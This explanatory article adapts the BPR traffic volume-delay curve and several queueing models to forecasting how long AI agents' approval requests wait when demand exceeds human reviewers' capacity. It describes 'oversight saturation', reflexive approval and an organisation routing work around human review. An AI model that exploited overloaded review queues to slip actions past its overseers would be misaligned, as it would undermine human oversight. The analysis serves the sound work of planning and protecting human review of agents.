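# The BPR volume-delay curve as a model of human review delay when AI agents exceed reviewer capacity

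## The BPR curve and the human review queue

The Bureau of Public Roads (BPR) curve is a formula that traffic planners use to estimate how long it takes to drive along a stretch of road when a given number of vehicles want to use it. The bureau, the predecessor of the US Federal Highway Administration, published the curve in 1964, and it is the best known of what engineers call volume-delay functions. Organisations that run AI agents (programs in which a language model carries out tasks by issuing commands and using software tools) now have a similar congestion problem, because people must approve some of the actions the agents propose, and proposals can arrive faster than people can read them. The BPR curve might be useful for forecasting how long those proposals will wait, since it converts a ratio of demand to capacity into a time.

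### The formula

The general form is

t = t0(1 + a·x^b)

Here t is the travel time on the road, and t0 is the free-flow travel time, the time the same drive takes on an empty road. The load ratio x, which traffic engineers call the volume-to-capacity ratio, is demand (the number of vehicles per hour trying to use the road) divided by capacity (the most it can carry per hour). The parameters a and b are adjustable. At x = 1, x^b equals one for any b, so a is the fractional increase in travel time over t0 when demand equals capacity. The exponent b controls where the growth happens. When b is high, traffic flows almost freely until demand nears capacity, then slows quickly. The graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) gives a = 0.15 and b = 4 as the common choice.

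Suppose ten reviewers each need six minutes per review, so together they can decide 100 requests an hour. Six minutes replaces the free-flow time in the formula. The curve then gives 6.06 minutes at 50 requests an hour, 6.37 at 80, and 6.9 at 100. Above 100, it keeps rising smoothly and never becomes infinite.

Boyles and colleagues point out that engineers originally estimated the standard values, 0.15 and 4, against "practical capacity", an obsolete measure equal to about 80 percent of a road's true capacity. They say it is a surprisingly common mistake to use true capacity with these values, which understates congestion. For the ten reviewers, a practical capacity of 80 an hour would put the load ratio at 1.25 when 100 requests arrive in an hour, and the forecast would be 8.2 minutes instead of 6.9. Transport researchers have proposed other values for use with true capacity. Horowitz's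 1991 values for freeways (0.83 and 5.5) would stretch a six-minute review to 11 minutes at full load, while the values that Dowling and colleagues proposed in 1997 for city arterials (0.05 and 10) would stretch it to only 6.3. These values describe particular kinds of road, so there is no reason to expect any of the pairs to suit a team of reviewers without a new estimate.

### What planners needed it for

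The curve comes from the Bureau of Public Roads' *Traffic assignment manual for application with large, high speed computer* (1964). In traffic assignment, transport planners start with estimates of how many people travel between each pair of districts and predict which routes drivers will take. The problem is circular because drivers choose routes by travel time, which depends on how many drivers choose each route.

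*Network Assignment and Validation*, a university course text, gives an example in which a thousand drivers choose between two roads. The road through town takes 10 minutes plus 0.02 minutes for every vehicle on it, and the bypass takes 15 minutes plus 0.005 minutes for every vehicle. If all the drivers go through town because that road is faster when empty, their trip takes 30 minutes, while the empty bypass would take 15. If they all switch, the bypass takes 20 minutes and the empty town road would take 10. Traffic settles into what planners call user equilibrium when 400 drivers go through town and 600 use the bypass, because both trips then take 18 minutes and nobody gains by switching.

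Two equations are enough for two roads, but a city network has tens of thousands of links, so the computer instead minimizes a single quantity: the area under each road's travel-time curve from zero to that road's volume, summed over all roads. Martin Beckmann reported in 1956 that traffic is at equilibrium when this sum is at its minimum. The method needs a travel-time function that is easy to integrate, and the BPR curve is one. With the standard parameters, the area for a road with volume v and capacity c is t0(v + 0.03·v^5/c^4). *Delay Estimation in Trip-Based Models*, a reference page for traffic forecasters, lists this closed-form integral among the requirements that the curve met, along with sloping smoothly upward and giving a travel time for every possible volume.

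That last property matters most for anyone who wants to borrow the curve, because the possible volumes include those above capacity. Boyles and colleagues explain that a function that rose to infinity at capacity would cause numerical trouble in the search for equilibrium, and that a hard cap on volume might make it impossible to place all the peak-hour traffic. The curve's finite values above capacity therefore help the computation whether or not real delays follow them.

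Sources disagree on how accurate the BPR curve is, even for road traffic. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) cites a review which found that the BPR function loses little or no accuracy compared with more complicated cost functions. *Discussion of travel delay in acceptable models in project-level traffic forecasting* says that travel times from a volume-delay function alone "must be viewed with suspicion", even after intensive calibration. The review compared the curve with other formulas of its kind, whereas the *Discussion* compares it with procedures that account for signal timing, intersection layout and opposing traffic. Errors in individual travel times matter less to a planner comparing two road schemes than to someone who needs to know how long a particular wait will be, as in forecasting review delay.

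### How a review queue works

A human review queue forms wherever an agent needs a person's permission to act. The agent proposes an action, such as running a shell command, changing a codebase or paying a supplier. A rule checks the proposal against the organisation's policy, lets routine actions through and sends the rest to a human reviewer, a step that engineers call escalation. The reviewer reads the proposed action and its context, then approves or rejects it. Review latency is the time from the agent's request to the human decision. It consists of the wait for a free reviewer plus the review itself, so when the queue is empty, only the six minutes of reviewing remain.

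Latency matters because an answer can come too late to be useful. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, compares the expected wait with the period in which the organisation could still undo the action without mounting cost. If no operator can get to the request in that time, the framework requires the system to treat the action as denied.

*What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation of teams that mix developers and agents, computes the backlog at the end of each work period as the previous backlog plus new escalations minus those resolved, with a minimum of zero. If 30 requests are open at nine o'clock, 90 more arrive in the next hour and the reviewers decide 100, then 20 are open at ten. The number they can decide depends on how many requests are open. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models the review centre as a single line in front of several identical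 experts, where the number of experts at work is the smaller of the number of requests and the number of experts. With four open requests, the ten reviewers decide 40 an hour, because six are idle. With ten or more, they decide 100 an hour, however long the line becomes.

A result from queueing theory, Little's law, ties the backlog to latency:

backlog = arrival rate × time in system

Suppose 80 requests arrive per hour and each stays open for an average of a quarter of an hour. By Little's law, the backlog averages 80 × 1/4 = 20 requests. If each review takes an average of a tenth of an hour, reviewers are working on eight of those requests on average and the other twelve are waiting. The law applies to long-run averages in a queue that does not keep growing, regardless of how irregularly requests arrive or in what order people take them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing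 human review of AI output, uses the law to calculate the expected time to review as backlog divided by throughput, so a backlog that grows without limit means a delay that does too.

Little's law cannot forecast latency by itself because it needs the backlog as an input, but it gives a quick way to check a forecast from another model. The BPR figure of 6.9 minutes at 100 requests an hour implies an average of 11.5 open requests, with ten under review and 1.5 waiting. Reviewers who are always busy could have a queue that short only if requests arrived, and reviews finished, at almost regular intervals.

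### Why demand may outrun reviewers

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) lists "agent throughput exceeding human review" as a risk factor. The Gradient Institute prepared the framework for Australia's industry department and published it in August. Reid and colleagues call the resulting failure "oversight saturation", in which the volume of agent activity overwhelms reviewers' attention and people start to trust the automated output too much or approve requests by reflex. The term is broader than overload, which is a load ratio above one. A team that approves by reflex may have a very short queue, and Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can go unnoticed long before any particular failure gets through.

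Some of the review load comes from harmless actions that a rule wrongly flags as suspicious. Most agent actions are harmless, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that in this situation even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm the review queue. If agents take 10,000 harmless actions an hour and the rule flags one percent of them, the ten reviewers receive 100 unnecessary requests an hour. This uses all their capacity and leaves none for reviewing harmful actions.

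Demand also grows with the agents' output, but capacity grows only when the organisation adds reviewers or gives them more time for review. The simulation in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* makes escalations proportional to the work that agents complete, and raises the rate as technical debt builds up. Proportionality is an assumption, but a natural one, because twice as many agents doing the same kind of work under the same rule should produce about twice as many requests.

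In a field study of software development, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one company that had set out to double its output of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before they go in). Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the pool of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. End-to-end cycle time rose. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. He, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review.

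These were mostly developers using AI tools, and their pull requests differ from an agent's command waiting for permission. Still, the case supports the expectation that AI can push demand past what reviewers can handle. It also complicates forecasts of delay, because much of the excess never joined a human queue.

### Matching roads to reviewers

Applying the BPR curve to human review requires matching each traffic quantity to a review quantity. Some matches are close, but others hold only under assumptions that a forecaster would have to check.

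| Road traffic | Human review | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, in the sense of vehicles that want to use the road per hour | Demand: requests that arrive per hour | Good, if the count covers all requests that arrive and not just those decided |
| Capacity | The most reviews per hour that the team can sustain at the required depth | Doubtful: reviewers can speed up by reading less carefully |
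| Volume-to-capacity ratio | Load ratio | As good as the two figures behind it |
| Free-flow travel time | Unloaded review time | Good for similar requests, doubtful when some take one minute and others an hour |
| Travel time under load | Review latency | Doubtful: vehicles slow one another down, whereas requests mostly wait their turn |
| Drivers' choice of route | Possibly, a choice between human and automated review | Doubtful: an agent usually cannot pick a faster queue |
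| The values 0.15 and 4 | Unknown | No basis without data from reviewers |

The quantity in the BPR formula can reasonably be matched to demand for review. Traffic textbooks often call this quantity "flow", but actual flow can never exceed capacity, and Boyles and colleagues advise reading it as demand. They add that demand on a road is hard to observe, because sensors count only the vehicles that get through. Demand is easier to observe in a review system, which can log each request when an agent makes it.

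Capacity is harder to estimate. To get a freeway's capacity, a planner can multiply the number of lanes by a standard figure, such as 2,100 vehicles per hour per lane. Nobody has a comparable figure for a person reviewing an agent's proposed database commands, and it would depend on how thorough the review has to be.

The BPR curve differs most from a review queue in where it places the delay. It spreads delay along the whole road and gives every vehicle the same travel time. Boyles and colleagues object to this even for traffic, because when demand exceeds capacity, the first vehicles meet hardly any delay and later ones may meet a great deal. At a bottleneck such as a lane closure, congestion also forms upstream of the narrow stretch, and vehicles that have passed it move freely. Bottlenecks are the part of traffic engineering that most resembles human review, and volume-delay functions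 handle them badly. In a review queue, requests pile up in front of the reviewers, and one that arrives at the end of a busy morning waits longer than one that arrived at the start.

Planners adopted the BPR curve because it is easy to integrate and stays finite above capacity, which helps a computer spread traffic over a network of routes. These properties are of little use for a single team of reviewers, which has no such network. The curve's remaining advantage is that, with the standard parameters, a forecaster needs only demand, capacity and the unloaded review time.

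### The comparison in the literature

Most writers on AI and human review have used models other than the BPR curve. In *Queue & AI*, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) briefly compare AI-assisted work with traffic at the end of their introduction. They write that a road carries cars smoothly until density passes a critical threshold, and then average speed collapses even though no single car has become slower. They then model review as a queue with random arrivals, one server that stands for the whole team, and review times that can vary in any way. The average waiting time contains the factor x/(1 − x), where x is the load ratio. This factor is 1 at a load ratio of 0.5, 4 at 0.8 and 19 at 0.95, and waits grow without bound once the ratio reaches one. The BPR curve, by contrast, has no threshold and adds just 15 percent to the uncongested time at capacity. Their comparison therefore supports the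 general idea that congestion matters in review, but not the BPR formula.

*SARC* and *Operating Imperfect AI* also use queueing theory, but with several reviewers. In *The Orchestration Tax is You*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) uses an analogy from computing. He describes the developer as a single serial processor that has to handle every judgement about the agents' work, so starting more agents does not increase the capacity for judgement.

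No published study appears to have fitted the BPR curve to records of human review. The idea that the curve describes reviewers as well as roads is a hypothesis, and the values 0.15 and 4 are not evidence about people who read agents' requests.

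## Measuring demand and reviewer capacity

A forecast of review delay starts with the load ratio. The forecaster has to measure demand and capacity in the same unit over the same period, and so must first decide what counts as one request.

### The unit of work

For agents that need permission to act, a convenient unit of demand is the review episode described in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents. The software pauses the action, shows the context to a reviewer, records the decision and resumes as the reviewer directs. In this design, an agent's request goes first to an orchestrator, a program that coordinates the agents and decides whether a person needs to see the request. The orchestrator can also start a review itself, for instance when an agent's costs mount up. Reviews should therefore be counted as they enter the human queue, because counting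 agents' requests would include those that never reach a person and miss the reviews that the orchestrator starts.

Other teams review pull requests, or transcripts of agents' work that a monitoring system has flagged. Any of these can be the unit if reviews of that kind take about the same time, but counting different kinds together makes the load ratio unreliable. Suppose ten reviewers receive 90 permission prompts that take two minutes each and ten pull requests that take 42 minutes each. That is 100 items and 600 minutes of work, exactly what ten people can do in an hour. If the next hour brings 80 prompts and 20 pull requests, the count is still 100, but the work rises to 1,000 minutes and the load ratio from 1 to 1.67. Hiroki Naito makes the same point about patents in *Flow-by-Flow*. An application with three claims and a ten-page specification counts as one submission, and so does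 an application with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references.

Traffic engineers handle mixed traffic by converting it to a common unit. In a study of Florida highways, *Development of Speed Models for Improving Travel Forecasting and Highway Performance Evaluation*, Moses, Mtoi and colleagues (2013) counted each truck as 1.5 passenger cars. A 42-minute pull request could likewise count as seven six-minute reviews. This corrects the load ratio but does not give a latency for each kind of request, since the pull request still takes 42 minutes once somebody opens it. When different people handle the two kinds, it is better to keep separate queues and calculate a load ratio for each.

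### Counting arrivals

Jameel's traffic engineering lecture notes, *Uninterrupted Flow Facilities* (2025), define a road's demand to include vehicles that have to queue or take another route. Traffic counts miss these vehicles, so the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Travel Model Speed Estimation and Post Processing Methods for Air Quality Analysis* (1997) uses simulations instead to compare speed formulas when demand exceeds capacity.

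Counts of completed reviews have the same limitation. If ten reviewers can complete 100 reviews an hour, they will complete 100 whether 100, 120, 150 or 200 requests arrive. Dividing completions by capacity therefore gives a load ratio of 1 in every case.

Counting arrivals directly is best, but a forecaster can also calculate them from the backlog. Moses and colleagues describe earlier road studies that estimated demand by adding the measured queue at a bottleneck to the bottleneck's capacity. In *Characterization and calibration of volume-to-capacity ratio in volume-delay functions on freeways*, Wu, Dutta and colleagues (2021) similarly treated the volume term in the BPR curve as queued demand when they fitted the curve to freeways around Phoenix. For a review queue, arrivals in an hour equal the requests decided, plus any that left the queue undecided, plus the growth in the backlog. If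 the backlog grows from 40 to 90 in an hour while reviewers decide 100 requests and none leave undecided, 150 requests arrived. Adding the full backlog of 90 instead of its growth of 50 would count the 40 earlier requests again.

Many organisations will have to change what they log. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends recording the reviewer, reasons and time of every decision, and monitoring how many requests are waiting. Decision times measure only completed reviews, so organisations also need to log when each request arrived to measure demand. AWS also recommends timeouts, which pass a request to a second reviewer or apply a safe default when nobody responds. Requests that time out still count as arrivals, even though they may never appear in the record of human decisions.

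Whether requests that bypass reviewers count as demand depends on the organisation's policy. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with any human review fell to 68 percent. If the policy required a human decision on the other 32 percent and people skipped it because they were busy, excluding those requests from demand would hide the overload. If the policy assigned them to an automated reviewer, they do not count as demand for human review.

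The counting period should also be short. For fitting curves to traffic data, Moses and colleagues advise intervals of no more than an hour, and preferably 15 minutes. If a team receives 800 requests over an eight-hour shift, the average is 100 an hour, but if 600 arrive in the first four hours, the team faces 150 an hour in the first half of the shift and 50 an hour in the second.

### Practical capacity and true capacity

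Traffic engineers have long used more than one definition of capacity. Kittelson's *Historical Overview of the Committee on Highway Capacity and Quality of Service* gives two from the 1950 Highway Capacity Manual, the standard American reference. "Possible capacity" was the largest number of vehicles that could pass a point in an hour under the prevailing conditions. "Practical capacity" was the largest number that could pass before crowding caused unreasonable delay, danger or loss of freedom to manoeuvre. Practical capacity is therefore lower than possible capacity, and it depends on how much delay someone considers unreasonable.

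Many members of the committee responsible for the manual came to believe that capacity should have a single definition. For the 1965 edition, they graded comfort separately, in levels of service from A to F. Level C replaced practical capacity, and level E replaced possible capacity, which later writers call true or actual capacity.

The BPR curve kept the older measure, practical capacity. In a 1991 report for the Federal Highway Administration, summarised in *Delay Estimation in Trip-Based Models*, Horowitz urged planners to replace practical capacity with true capacity, measured at level E, and to adopt new parameter values that differ by class of road. The *HPMS Field Manual* (2002), a federal guide to reporting highway data, also bases its capacity calculations on level E. The term "practical capacity" still has more than one meaning. Moses and colleagues use it for the 99th percentile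 of the hourly flows they observed.

If ten reviewers have a true capacity of 100 reviews an hour, using a practical capacity of 80 instead raises the load ratio by 25% at every level of demand. The BPR curve raises this ratio to the fourth power, so the delay it adds is about 2.44 times as large (1.25⁴ ≈ 2.44).

A test of whether a review team is overloaded should divide demand by the team's true capacity. At 90 requests an hour, dividing by a practical capacity of 80 gives a ratio of 1.13, even though the team can decide every request and its backlog need not keep growing. A manager might still use 80 as a staffing target to keep waits short.

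### Building capacity from reviewers' time

The number of completed reviews measures capacity only when reviewers always have work waiting. A team that keeps up completes as many requests as it receives, so the number measures demand instead. Moses and colleagues had the same problem on rural Florida freeways with two lanes in each direction, where traffic was too light to measure capacity. The 99th-percentile flow was 937 passenger cars per lane per hour, while the state transport department's recommended figure was 1,750.

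O. K. Normann, an engineer at the Bureau of Public Roads, faced the same difficulty in measuring the capacity of four-lane highways that were almost never congested. As Kittelson recounts, Normann recorded when successive vehicles passed two points a known distance apart and calculated their speeds. The closer together two vehicles were, the smaller the difference between their speeds. The difference vanished at a gap of about two seconds, which he took as the spacing at capacity. At that spacing, a lane carries 1,800 vehicles an hour.

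A forecaster can do much the same for a team that has never been overloaded by timing individual reviews:

capacity = reviewers × working minutes per hour ÷ mean minutes per review

For the ten reviewers, if they work for all 60 minutes, this gives 10 × 60 ÷ 6 = 100 requests an hour.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito writes the same relationship as a constraint on proper review:

V × L ≤ C

In Naito's notation, V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one takes, and C is the reviewer time available. The capacity in reviews per period is therefore C/L, and the load ratio is VL/C. The ten reviewers have 600 minutes in each hour. At 150 requests an hour and six minutes per review, they would need 900 minutes, so the coverage ratio C/(VL), the inverse of the load ratio, is two-thirds. Naito writes that some outputs then go unreviewed or each one gets a less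 thorough review, but in a queue the excess can also wait.

Both L and C refer to review at the depth the organisation requires. Otherwise, a team could appear to gain capacity by doing worse work. If reviewers under pressure cut each review from six minutes to four, they would decide 150 requests an hour, and a forecaster who used that figure as C would calculate a load ratio of 1 instead of the correct 1.5. The organisation therefore has to specify what a reviewer must check, then time reviewers who make all the checks with no queue behind them. If completions later exceed the calculated capacity, either the reviews have become less thorough or the capacity figure was too low. Counted traffic could similarly exceed capacity in a Los Angeles road study because the capacity was only an estimate.

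Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity. The arithmetic is sound, but it is useful only if L and C are stable enough to measure, and Naito expects fatigue or overload to reduce C.

Naito's L includes the work of identifying what kind of statement an output contains, judging it and responding to it, for example by drafting a reasoned rejection. A timer that stops when the reviewer clicks "reject" leaves out the time spent writing the reasons afterward.

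The formula also needs the mean review time, which can differ greatly from the typical time. If nine reviews in ten take four minutes and the tenth takes 24, the mean is six minutes but the median is four. Using the median would put capacity at 150 reviews an hour instead of 100. A sample of reviews completed by noon has a similar bias, because it omits long reviews that are still open.

Review times this uneven have a standard deviation of six minutes, so a small sample gives a very uncertain estimate of capacity. With 50 reviews and a measured mean of six minutes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4.3 to 7.7 minutes, which corresponds to a capacity between 78 and 138 reviews an hour. With 400 reviews, the capacity range narrows to between 91 and 111.

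The available time, C, is usually less than the hours on the rota. An hour of breaks and half an hour of meetings reduce an eight-hour shift to six and a half hours of reviewing. Ten people then complete 650 six-minute reviews in a shift instead of 800, an average of 81 an hour. Keeping ten reviewers at work throughout the shift would take 13 people. Interruptions also take time, as do some agent actions that create no request. For example, AWS's guidance has a "notify" tier for medium-risk actions that go ahead while an operator stays aware of them. If interruptions and notifications take ten minutes of each reviewer's hour, ten reviewers can decide only 83 requests an hour.

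Rejected work often returns, which adds to demand. Suppose reviewers can decide 100 requests an hour, 80 new requests arrive each hour, and agents revise and resubmit a fifth of everything that reviewers decide. If the team keeps up, total arrivals settle at 80 ÷ 0.8 = 100 an hour, and the load ratio is 1 instead of 0.8. With 100 new requests an hour, the team cannot keep up. It decides 100, of which 20 come back, so 120 arrive each hour. A log that records every submission separately already includes these returns, so adding them again would count them twice.

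### Ten reviewers over an eight-hour shift

The ten-reviewer example assumes that ten people are reviewing at all times, with others covering their breaks, and that each review takes six minutes on average at the required depth. Capacity is therefore 100 reviews an hour, or 800 in the shift. Demand stays at one of five levels throughout the shift and includes resubmitted work. The table gives the load ratio at each level, along with the ratios if practical capacity were used instead or if reviews actually took eight minutes on average.

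| Requests per hour | Requests per shift | Load ratio (capacity 100) | With practical capacity (80) | With eight-minute reviews (capacity 75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 640 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 800 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 120 | 960 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 150 | 1,200 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 200 | 1,600 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.67 |

The six-minute figure could easily be two minutes too low, for example if it leaves out the time reviewers spend recording their reasons. At 80 requests an hour, the forecaster would then believe that a fifth of the team's capacity was spare when the team was overloaded. The error affects the BPR forecast twice, because the review time is used to calculate capacity and is also the curve's unloaded review time. At 100 requests an hour, the curve gives 6.9 minutes with the wrong figure and 11.8 with the right one.

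Road planners have often worked with inputs no better than this. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, planning agencies usually took capacities and free-flow speeds from tables based on road type and surroundings because they lacked the resources to measure them. The department cites research by Dowling in which replacing the tabulated values with actual ones halved the BPR curve's error in estimating speed. It also reports that many modellers adjusted these values until their models reproduced the observed traffic volumes. A review team could similarly adjust its minutes per review until a forecast matched last month's delays, but the resulting figure would no longer measure how long a proper review takes.

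## What the curve predicts past capacity, and what a queue does

For the ten reviewers, the BPR forecast of review latency rises from 6.9 minutes at capacity to 7.9 at a load ratio of 1.2, 10.6 at 1.5 and 20.4 at 2. Under this forecast, a team that receives 50 percent more work than it can do takes less than five minutes longer to answer than an otherwise idle team.

That cannot be right if the overload lasts all day. At 150 requests an hour, the reviewers fall behind by 50 requests every hour. After an eight-hour shift, 400 requests are still open. The whole team needs four hours to clear them, so the last request to arrive will wait about four hours, not 4.6 minutes.

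### Delay in a fluid queue

A fluid queue turns this reasoning into a formula. It treats requests as a continuous flow, so it ignores chance variation in when they arrive and how long each review takes. Suppose that the queue is empty at the start of the shift, demand stays constant, reviewers take requests in order of arrival, and every request stays until someone decides it. If demand exceeds capacity, then after T hours

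backlog = (demand − capacity) × T

A request that arrives at that moment waits until the reviewers have cleared everything ahead of it. Dividing the backlog by capacity gives its wait:

wait of the last arrival = T(x − 1)

The first request of the shift does not wait at all, and the wait grows in a straight line from then on. The average is therefore half the last arrival's wait:

average wait = T(x − 1)/2

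For the eight-hour shift, T is 8. The table assumes that the reviewers stay late until they have decided every request.

| Load ratio | BPR latency | Backlog after eight hours | Wait of the last arrival | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 6.9 min | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 7.9 min | 160 | 1 h 36 min | 48 min |
| 1.5 | 10.6 min | 400 | 4 h | 2 h |
| 2.0 | 20.4 min | 800 | 8 h | 4 h |

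The BPR figures include the six-minute review, which the queue's waits exclude. Without the review, the BPR curve adds 1.9 minutes at a ratio of 1.2, 4.6 at 1.5 and 14.4 at 2. The fluid queue's average wait is about 26 times that delay at ratios of 1.2 and 1.5, and 17 times at 2.

Adding up the waiting time gives the same average. At 150 requests an hour, 1,200 requests arrive in the shift, and the team needs 12 hours to decide them. The backlog climbs to 400 over eight hours and falls back to zero over the next four, so it averages 200 over the 12 hours. The requests wait a total of 2,400 hours, or an average of two hours each.

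### How long the overload lasts

The fluid formula includes T, the length of the overload, but the BPR curve does not. If 150 requests an hour arrive for 15 minutes, the average wait is just under four minutes. The average wait rises to 15 minutes if they arrive for an hour, and to two hours if they arrive for eight. The BPR curve adds 4.6 minutes in all three cases.

Setting the two delays equal shows what length of overload would make the curve correct:

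T = 0.3 × t0 × x⁴/(x − 1)

With six-minute reviews, the standard curve matches the average delay of an overload that lasts about 19 minutes at a load ratio of 1.2, 18 minutes at 1.5 and 29 minutes at 2. If the overload is shorter than 17 minutes, the curve overstates the average wait at every load ratio.

Even in a long overload, the BPR delay eventually exceeds the queue's average wait, because it rises with the fourth power of x while the wait in a fluid queue rises in proportion to x − 1. For an eight-hour overload, the two curves cross just above x = 1 and again near x = 6, where both give an average wait of about 20 hours. At x = 10, which the team would reach if a thousand requests arrived every hour, the BPR curve adds 150 hours and the fluid queue only 36. For a one-hour overload, the second crossing is near x = 2.8. No single correction factor can make the curve match the queue,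 because the size and direction of its error depend on both the load ratio and the duration.

The curve also makes delay proportional to the unloaded review time. Suppose a second team has twenty reviewers who take twelve minutes per request. Its capacity is also 100 requests an hour, so at 150 an hour it builds up the same backlog and clears it in the same time. The average wait is two hours for both teams, but the BPR curve predicts a delay of 4.6 minutes for the first and 9.1 minutes for the second.

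### Backlog at the start of the next day

If the reviewers go home after eight hours instead of staying to clear the queue, the 400 open requests, a third of the day's arrivals, each wait another 16 hours overnight. This raises the average wait for all the day's requests from 2 hours to 7 hours 20 minutes.

The next morning's first request joins the queue behind those 400 and needs four hours of the team's working time before anyone opens it. If demand continues at 150 an hour, the average wait on day n, counted in working hours, is

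(n − ½) × T(x − 1)

The delay is two hours on the first day, six on the second and 18 on the fifth, which the team ends with a backlog of 2,000. The BPR curve predicts 10.6 minutes for each day.

The delay continues after demand falls. When 80 new requests arrive each hour, the team can reduce the backlog by only 20 an hour, so clearing 400 requests takes 20 working hours, or two and a half shifts. The load ratio during those shifts is 0.8, so the curve gives 6.4 minutes, but the first request after the bad day waits four hours.

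Traffic engineers have dealt with this by tracking the queue separately. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes a procedure in which Richard Dowling and Alexander Skabardonis calculated speeds for each hour of the peak, added queueing delay wherever demand exceeded capacity, and carried the remaining queue into the next hour. They checked it against simulations of a freeway and an arterial street in Hayward, California. The procedure does not account for how far a queue stretches back along the road, but the resulting overestimates and underestimates appeared to cancel out in these limited tests.

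Another approach keeps the BPR formula and adds a term for the queue. *Modeling the residual queue and queue-dependent capacity in a static traffic assignment* (2025) uses

t = t0(1 + a(v/c)^b) + α(Q/c)^m

where v is now the flow that gets through, c is capacity, Q is the queue left over, and α and m are adjustable. Once a queue exists, v equals c, so the BPR part stays at t0(1 + a) and all further delay comes from the queue. With a = 0.15 and with α and m both set to 1, the ten reviewers' backlog of 400 gives 6.9 minutes plus four hours. The BPR part then contributes almost nothing to the forecast. The model also allows capacity itself to depend on the length of the queue.

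### Waits below capacity

The fluid queue has the opposite weakness, because it gives no wait at all until demand exceeds capacity. Real requests arrive irregularly, and several may come at once while the reviewers are busy. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo apply to AI-assisted work, gives the average wait that results:

average wait = x/(1 − x) × (1 + cs²)/2 × s

Here s is the average service time, and cs is the standard deviation of service times divided by their mean. The formula assumes random arrivals and a single server, so the ten reviewers count as one reviewer who takes 0.6 minutes per request. If cs is 1, the average wait is 2.4 minutes at a load ratio of 0.8, 5.4 minutes at 0.9, 11.4 at 0.95 and 59 at 0.99.

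The first factor makes the wait climb steeply because the team can clear chance backlogs only with its spare capacity. Suppose a busy spell leaves 20 extra requests in the queue. If requests arrive at 80 an hour, the team catches up in about an hour. At 90 it needs two hours, and at 99 it needs 20, by which time other busy spells have probably added to the queue. The team cannot make up for this in quiet spells, because it cannot review requests before they arrive.

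The second factor accounts for uneven review times. It equals one half when every review takes the same time. When nine reviews in ten take four minutes and the tenth takes 24, the standard deviation equals the mean, so cs is 1 and the wait is double what it would be with equal review times. Long reviews have this effect because a new request is likely to arrive during one. Here they are only a tenth of reviews but take up 40 percent of the reviewers' time.

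A few very long reviews affect the wait even more. Suppose that 98 of every 100 reviews take 4 minutes and the other two take 104 minutes. The mean is still 6 minutes, so capacity and the load ratio do not change, but cs² rises to 5.4. At a load ratio of 0.9, the formula gives an average wait of 17 minutes, compared with 2.7 minutes if every review took exactly 6. The BPR curve gives the same forecast in both cases because it uses only the mean.

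Treating ten people as one fast reviewer overstates the wait, because when one of the ten is busy, another may be free. It also understates the review time, since each request still needs six minutes of one person's time, not 0.6. If review times follow an exponential distribution, for which cs is 1, the exact average wait for ten reviewers is 1.2 minutes at a load ratio of 0.8, 4.0 at 0.9 and 9.9 at 0.95. There is no known exact formula for several reviewers with arbitrary review times, but a common approximation multiplies these waits by the same variability factor, (1 + cs²)/2.

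The queue model predicts longer delays than the BPR curve even when the team is below capacity. At a load ratio of 0.95, the BPR curve adds 0.7 minutes to the six-minute review, while the ten-reviewer queue adds 9.9 minutes. The queue's wait is longer if agents send requests in bursts, and it is limited if agents stop until they get an answer.

### Akçelik's function

At a load ratio of exactly 1, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives an infinite wait and the fluid queue gives zero wait. Neither result describes an eight-hour shift that starts with an empty queue. The Pollaczek–Khinchine wait is a long-run average, and a queue near capacity can take longer than a shift to approach it.

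The traffic engineer Akçelik (1991), in *Travel Time Functions for Transport Planning Purposes*, proposed a function that covers both sides of capacity. He used a technique called coordinate transformation, which bends the long-run curve so that it approaches the fluid queue's straight line instead of going to infinity at x = 1. For a review queue, the function is

t = t0 + (T/4) × [(x − 1) + √((x − 1)² + 8Jx/(cT))]

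where c is capacity and J is a delay parameter that reflects variability.

To see what happens well above capacity, note that the term with J becomes small next to (x − 1)². The square root then comes close to x − 1, the bracket to 2(x − 1), and the delay to T(x − 1)/2, which is the fluid queue's average wait. Well below capacity, for a long period, the delay comes close to

(J/c) × x/(1 − x)

If J equals (1 + cs²)/2, this is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula for a single fast reviewer. A forecaster can therefore make a first estimate of J from the spread of review times. For the ten reviewers, cs is 1, so J is also 1.

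The next table gives average latency in minutes over an eight-hour shift, including the six-minute review. The long-run column uses the single-reviewer approximation for the wait.

| Load ratio | BPR | Long-run formula | Fluid queue | Akçelik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 6 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 6 | 10.5 |
| 1.0 | 6.9 | infinite | 6 | 18 |
| 1.2 | 7.9 | infinite | 54 | 57 |
| 1.5 | 10.6 | infinite | 126 | 128 |
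| 2.0 | 20.4 | infinite | 246 | 247 |

The function matters most near capacity. At x = 1, it gives 12 minutes of waiting, while the BPR curve adds less than one minute. At x = 1.5, it differs from the fluid queue by only about two minutes, so a forecaster who expects a long, heavy overload could use the simpler fluid-queue formula.

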